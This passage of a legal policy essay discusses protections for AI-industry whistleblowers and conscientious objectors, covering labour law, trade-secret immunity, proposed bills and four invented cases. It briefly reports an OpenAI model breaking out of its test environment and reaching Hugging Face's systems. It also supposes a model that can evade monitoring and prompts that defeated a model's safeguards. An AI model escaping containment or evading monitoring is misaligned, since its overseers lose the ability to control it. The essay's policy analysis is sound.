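These objectors mostly kept within trade-secret law by giving opinions and describing how managers had behaved, which also limited what the public could learn from them. A reader of Coxon's opening lines would learn that a well-placed researcher was alarmed, but not which test results, if any, had alarmed him.

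### Does labour law protect a group that refuses?

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States, with or without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection", but it excludes supervisors. The protection covers action over pay and working conditions, but usually not protests about how a customer uses the company's product. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their pay dispute.

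Protection also depends on the form of the protest. Employees who strike are generally protected, but those who stay at work and refuse only the tasks they dislike usually are not. Employees who occupy an office can also lose protection. If the drone engineer and ten colleagues refused the targeting project but carried on with their other work, the company could probably dismiss them all. They would have a better case if they could connect the refusal to their own working conditions, for example by showing that managers had lied to them about what they were building.

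A union could negotiate a right to refuse. On 12 November 2026, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles disputes over union recognition, to open the way to a ballot at Google DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The company replied that it had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and had acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff turn down projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately. Staff had not yet voted at the start of December.

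Winning the ballot would not by itself secure this right. The statutory procedure requires a British employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to discuss more. The union would have to persuade or pressure Google to negotiate about refusals on grounds of conscience.

### Should engineers have a conscience clause?

The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, called on technology companies in its 2018 report to protect conscientious objectors. It wanted workers to know what they were building and to be able to decline the work without punishment. At Clarifai, Zeiler said he had briefed everyone he asked to join the military project, but one person who worked on it told reporters that many of the team were not entirely clear about its purpose. Those people could not have used a right to refuse, because they did not know enough about the project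 to object to it.

AI Now addressed its recommendation to companies, which can easily withdraw a policy, as Google did with its principles. Poulson called for legislation to protect both whistleblowers and conscientious objectors.

The most developed model comes from medicine. Since 1973, US federal law has barred hospitals that receive certain public funds from punishing staff who refuse to take part in abortions or sterilisations because of religious beliefs or moral convictions. A related provision covers anyone asked to assist in health research funded by the federal health department. Under that provision, if the department had funded the research, a refusal like Grace Pierce's would not need to rest on a clear mandate of public policy.

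Congress has also accepted conscientious objection to lawful killing by the state. Prison employees and people who work in prisons under contract do not have to take part in a federal execution if it violates their moral or religious convictions. A statute could similarly excuse a contractor's engineer from building a system that selects human targets.

These clauses work partly because they name a specific act, but people still disagree about how far they extend. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets staff refuse to "participate" in an abortion except in an emergency. In a 2014 case about two Glasgow midwives, the UK Supreme Court held that this covers hands-on work but not supervising the colleagues who do it. The question would come up constantly with AI, since the same model can write emails and plan air strikes. A narrow clause would cover the engineer who adapts the model for targeting,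 while a broad one might let anyone at the company refuse almost anything.

Employers object that they must be able to staff lawful work. The majority in *Pierce* feared "chaos" if one researcher could decide, on grounds of conscience, whether a project continued. Pashman replied that Pierce had claimed no such power, since Ortho had reassigned people and continued the project without her. He was right about a single objector at a large company. But Google's air-gap engineers show that a few specialists can sometimes block a contract, and a government might reasonably ask why they should decide what its armed forces can buy.

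A right to a transfer would answer most of this objection. The engineer would have to move if the company had other suitable work, and the company could replace her on the project. The right would need an exception for companies with no other work to offer. It would also be fair to treat someone who joined a weapons manufacturer differently from someone like Liguori, who told Breese that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined DeepMind.

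### A trade-secret defence for objectors

A conscience clause would protect a worker who refuses to build a system, but not one who reveals trade secrets to explain why. None of the proposals above includes a trade-secret defence specifically for objectors. AI Now's 2018 report recommended that companies selling AI to governments waive trade secrecy, but the waiver was meant to let outsiders audit the systems.

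Such a defence would have to cover a worker who reports no violation and may not think the system is unsafe. It could let her state what kind of system she refused to build, who would use it and why she objected, without revealing how it works. The drone engineer could tell colleagues and a new employer that her company was building targeting software for the military, but not share the software's error rates or code. She would also need protection from NDA and non-disparagement claims, because most of what an objector wants to say is not a trade secret.

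Her union representative and lawyer might need more detail to argue that her objection was serious or that the company could have reassigned her. The defence could let her share it with them in confidence, as the EU directive already does for workers' representatives. If she sues over her dismissal, the federal immunity already covers what she files under seal. It probably also covers what she shows her lawyer if she suspects that the dismissal was illegal, for instance because her objection was religious. A secular objector in a state that gives her no claim has no such violation to suspect, so the immunity probably would not cover what she shows her lawyer.

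Whether an objector may name the customer would be the hardest detail to settle. She can hardly explain her refusal without saying that the system was for the Pentagon or a foreign police force. Yet an unannounced contract can be a valuable secret, and a competitor could use the news to make its own bid. The defence might let her name only the type of customer until the contract becomes public. For classified contracts, even that could reveal too much, and a change to trade-secret law would not protect her from prosecution.

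## How would an amended law decide hard cases?

Congress could close the widest gaps in the federal trade-secret immunity by rewriting a few lines, but none of the main AI whistleblower bills would do so. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons offered protections nearly identical to those in the AI WPA as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). A House discussion draft from the same month, the Great American AI Act, would forbid retaliation against workers who lawfully report violations of federal AI law. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would also override, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models. That could remove SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks that break no law, without replacing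 it.

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) make the most direct request for a wider immunity. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, they ask Congress to extend the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare. The Whistleblowing International Network, an association of groups that support whistleblowers, posted the paper in June 2025. Two of the co-authors, Abra Ganz of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment and Karl Koch of OAISIS, also wrote the AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide and helped write its analysis of the AI WPA, so agreement among these documents is not independent support.

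### What should the immunity cover?

Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and sent the evidence to a federal official, the immunity would have protected her only if she suspected a violation of law.

Congress could extend the law to cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. LawAI recommends this wording for AI whistleblower laws, and it is safer than "significant risk to public welfare" because judges have long applied it to federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. However, officials would receive trade secrets about conduct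 they may have no power to stop, and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft by hackers.

Wilson and colleagues would also protect reports that a company has broken its own public commitments. A broken promise is easier to prove than a danger, but it may be trivial, and a company could respond by promising less. If the immunity already covered reports of serious dangers, extending it to broken promises would bring little benefit.

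Ganz and Koch want to replace the word "solely" with a test that protects workers who hold a reasonable belief, whatever their motive, which would stop employers from searching a worker's messages for a grudge. However, the immunity now requires only a "suspected" violation, so a reasonable-belief test could take protection away from a worker who honestly suspects a crime on little evidence. Congress could avoid this by keeping "suspected" for violations and requiring a reasonable belief only for dangers that break no law.

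Deleting "solely" would also weaken the link between the worker's concern and the documents she hands over. She might send an official one alarming test along with the company's entire code base. The amended law could limit protection to information that she reasonably believes helps to show the violation or danger.

For contract claims, LawAI's model is 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, a securities whistleblower law whose rights no agreement can waive. Copying its no-waiver clause into the trade-secret immunity would not be enough, because the immunity covers only trade-secret claims and an employer could still sue over an NDA. Congress would have to state that a protected report creates no liability under a contract either. Employers would then lose a remedy when a report includes confidential information that isn't a trade secret, such as a colleague's medical records, which is another reason to limit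 the immunity to relevant material.

Even immunity from lawsuits would not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. A company that controls a worker's shares can cancel them without suing anyone. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add one sentence making such a cancellation unlawful retaliation.

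### Who may report, and to whom?

The federal immunity already covers contractors and outside testers, but it protects "an individual", which in federal statutes ordinarily means a human being. If an evaluator's organisation sends the evidence to a regulator, the organisation may have no immunity. Gitau and colleagues propose changing "individual" to "person" in the AI WPA, as in the False Claims Act, so that the bill covers organisations. The trade-secret immunity needs the same change.

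Narrow definitions have defeated many whistleblowers' claims. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Senators Leahy and Grassley that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud. Many of those workers lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the law in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. California legislators instead narrowed eligibility through late amendments to SB 53, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

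Gitau and colleagues suggest covering everyone with written permission to use a non-public AI system, which would include unpaid testers. This would also create disputes over access, because a company can retaliate against a tester by suspending her account, but it needs to be able to suspend people who misuse the system. Ganz and Koch would also protect "duty speech", meaning warnings that are part of the worker's job. Otherwise an employer could argue that an evaluator who reported a failed test was doing ordinary work and not whistleblowing.

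Whoever receives a report must be able to understand a trade secret and keep it confidential. LawAI suggests a designated government office or hotline, and would consider making it the only protected route for reporting dangers that break no law if companies are worried about their trade secrets. A federal rule on hazardous chemicals, cited by Wilson and colleagues, is a precedent for this kind of sharing. It requires employers to give trade secrets to people investigating accidents or checking compliance, who may have to sign confidentiality agreements.

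The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) offers a more detailed model. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to accept confidential reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Only staff with a specific need to know could read them. The draft would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government scale. But the director would have to review only developers' reports. Reviewing reports from the public is optional (the draft says "may" instead of "shall"), so a worker's warning could go unread.

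An exclusive channel would give that office great power over what the rest of the government learns. An office set up for advanced AI models might also have nobody who can test a robot's grip. A sensible compromise would let workers report violations to any official, as they can now, and report dangers that break no law to a short list of technical agencies, state attorneys general and congressional committees. The attorneys general and committees would need secure systems to receive the material.

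### Could the law end a weak lawsuit early?

Under section 1833(a) of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, the trade-secret chapter does not "create a private right of action for" a disclosure that meets the immunity's conditions. This supports Menell's view that the employer should have no case to bring, but the section does not set a procedure for deciding whether a disclosure qualifies.

Congress could create an early-dismissal procedure by building on Menell's sworn statement. The worker would list the files she took and everyone who received them. The judge would pause the rest of the case and dismiss the claims over her report unless the employer produced evidence that the files went to someone else or were used for another purpose. Employers would object that this evidence may be on the worker's laptop. A court-appointed expert could search the laptop for transfers without showing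 the employer her messages to officials. The search would protect her report but would still be expensive and intrusive.

A deadline for deciding early dismissal would matter as much as the legal test. Wilson and colleagues note that federal officials took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. An early-dismissal rule would be useless to a worker paying a lawyer by the hour if the decision took that long.

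The DTSA already lets a judge order an employer that sued in bad faith to pay the defendant's legal fees, but bad faith is hard to prove. Ganz and Koch favour one-way fee awards in retaliation cases, which let only a winning worker recover fees. Congress could apply this to employers' claims over protected reports, with an exception if the worker's sworn statement was false. A company that sued on an honest but mistaken suspicion would pay both sides' lawyers. That seems fair, as long as the rule applies only to claims over the report and not to the rest of a trade-secret case.

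Workers also need to know about the protection before they decide whether to speak. One AI employee said in a survey by OAISIS, Koch's group, that using government channels "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". That belief may have been wrong, depending on what the employee would have reported. Ganz and Koch recommend workplace posters, or an annual written notice that each employee must acknowledge.

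The existing penalty for leaving the notice out of a contract is too mild to change much. A stronger rule could bar the employer from enforcing an NDA against anyone who did not receive the notice. Congress should exempt trade-secret claims from that rule, because otherwise a clerical mistake could protect a thief. Fines are another option. The SEC punishes companies for imposing agreements that impede reports to it, whether or not anyone stays silent, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. But Sayidali and colleagues observe that companies keep writing unenforceable NDAs because the agreements still deter people.

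### Four cases under three laws

These choices could produce two different laws. The wider confidential immunity would protect anyone from trade-secret and contract claims for giving relevant information, in confidence, to a lawyer or permitted official. The person would have to suspect a violation of law or reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger. The public-interest defence would leave the present immunity unchanged and let a judge excuse any other disclosure, including one to the press, if the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. It would also apply to contract claims.

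Consider four invented cases, all in the United States:

- An evaluator at an outside testing organisation learns that a California AI developer has published a passing score for a bioweapons test that its model failed. She sends the original scores, in confidence, to the state attorney general.
- A robotics engineer finds that her company's luggage robot for hotels can crush a guest's hand. The company has told the hotels, and no rule forbids the design. She sends the force measurements and motor settings, in confidence, to a federal safety agency on the list.
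- A researcher finds that a model can help intruders break into hospital networks. Her managers suppress the report, although releasing the model is lawful. She warns the state attorney general in confidence, hears nothing for two months and gives the report to a newspaper. Its appendix contains the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, but the newspaper prints only the results.
- An engineer refuses to work on drone software that selects human targets. The project is lawful, unclassified and unannounced. She writes online that no machine should decide whom to kill, names the customer and gives the software's error rate.

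| | Present US law | Wider confidential immunity | Public-interest defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified results | Immune from a trade-secret claim, but not clearly from an NDA claim | Immune from both | Immune from a trade-secret claim and probably excused under the NDA |
| Crushing hazard | Exposed to both claims | Immune from both | Probably excused |
| Suppressed report | Exposed to both claims | Immune for telling the official, exposed for telling the newspaper | Probably excused for the results, but perhaps not for the appendix |
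| Weapons project | Exposed for the customer's name and the error rate | No change | Uncertain for the name, probably liable for the error rate |

The evaluator has the easiest case, because she is reporting a suspected violation of SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The NDA is still a risk, because SB 53 only stops a developer from enforcing one against its own covered employees, and she works for someone else. The developer could sue her organisation, or sue her if she signed a personal agreement. A judge might refuse to enforce a contract that hides a falsified safety test, but the wider immunity would remove the doubt for both her and her organisation. The public-interest defence would probably succeed too, after a longer argument.

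The robotics engineer gains most from the wider immunity. Under present law, she could argue that the robot's force is not a secret, because any hotel guest could discover it, but that argument does not cover the motor settings. She also has no violation to report, because the robot is for hotels. If it were for homes, she might have one, since federal law requires makers of consumer products to report serious hazards. The wider immunity would cover her because her measurements make the danger specific and a crushed hand is serious enough to make it substantial. She would still have immunity if the agency later disagreed, as long as her belief was reasonable.

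The public-interest defence should also excuse the engineer, because she told only an official and the secret is still safe. But she would have to predict that it would before sending anything, so a cautious engineer might leave out the motor settings, which the agency would need to reproduce the fault.

The two amended laws differ most clearly in the researcher's case. The wider immunity would protect her first report even though the model's release broke no law, but it would not cover her disclosure to the newspaper. Wilson and colleagues intend this result, since they would prohibit public disclosure of trade secrets. If the attorney general's office does nothing, her only remaining protected option is to try another official.

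Under the public-interest defence, her two-month wait and the danger to hospitals would count heavily in her favour. The appendix weakens her case because she could have withheld the prompts. The newspaper's decision not to print them reduces the harm, but she had already disclosed them to a reporter. She could answer that the reporter needed them to check her claim with an independent expert. Judges might disagree about whether to accept this, so a lawyer could not tell her with confidence in advance whether the defence would succeed.

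Under all three laws, the engineer who refuses the weapons project can state her moral objection without revealing a trade secret, though she might still breach a non-disparagement clause. The customer's name may be a trade secret, since the contract is unannounced. The wider immunity does not protect her, because she told the public. She could argue under the public-interest defence that people should know a company is building such a weapon. Publishing the error rate is harder to excuse, because she could have reported it to the Pentagon's inspector general first.

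Both amended laws apply only to lawsuits, so neither would stop an employer from dismissing any of these workers. The AI WPA would probably protect the robotics engineer's job if her company had failed to respond appropriately to the hazard. It would not protect the researcher for going to the newspaper or the weapons engineer for refusing. Wilson and colleagues' proposal would let workers decline tasks that they reasonably believe pose a significant risk to public welfare. A moral objection alone would not meet that test, but evidence that the software mistakes civilians for soldiers might, if "public" includes people abroad. The weapons engineer's best argument for keeping her job is therefore the software's error rate, although that is also the riskiest detail in her post.

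### When the whistleblower also helps a competitor

Suppose an engineer accepts a job at a rival AI company. In her last week she copies a test log showing that her employer's model can evade monitoring, along with 4,000 files of training code. She sends the log to a listed agency and takes the code to her new employer. When her old company sues, she says she is a whistleblower.

Immunity covers a particular disclosure, not the person who makes it, so she is immune for sending the log to the agency but liable for giving the code to the rival. Prosecutors could also charge her with trade-secret theft. This limit on immunity largely addresses LawAI's concern that companies could obtain each other's secrets by poaching staff. Checking whether her report was true would not expose the theft, because the danger is real. A test of motive would not work well either, because she may sincerely want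 the agency to act.

A carelessly drafted amendment could still help her. The present immunity covers disclosure to "an attorney", who need not be the worker's own. Without the word "solely", she might give the code to the rival's lawyer and claim protection. The amended law should therefore cover disclosure only to a lawyer whom she consults about her own legal position or about making a report, and who does not represent a competitor. It should also protect copying only if the files are relevant to the report. Otherwise she could send all the code to the agency and argue that she had a right to take it.

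One proposed job protection could also reward tactical reports. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume that a dismissal or other punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. An engineer who expects her employer to discover the copying could file a report first to gain this protection. The employer would then have to rebut the presumption, which it could do with records showing that she sent the code to the rival.

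These safeguards would place some burdens on honest workers. A researcher who reports a danger and later joins a competitor, as often happens in the industry, could expect her former employer to suspect her. She might have to account under oath for every file and let an expert inspect her devices. The law could limit these burdens by requiring specific evidence of a transfer, such as an upload record, rather than just a change of employer. It could also let her deposit her copies with the court instead of returning them to the company, to preserve the evidence.

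Limiting who may receive the information also has drawbacks. An honest engineer who asks a friend for advice could lose protection if the friend turns out to be a lawyer for another AI company. If she discovers that a rival's model has the same dangerous fault, she cannot safely send the rival her test log. She has to give it to an agency and rely on the agency to warn the rival in time.
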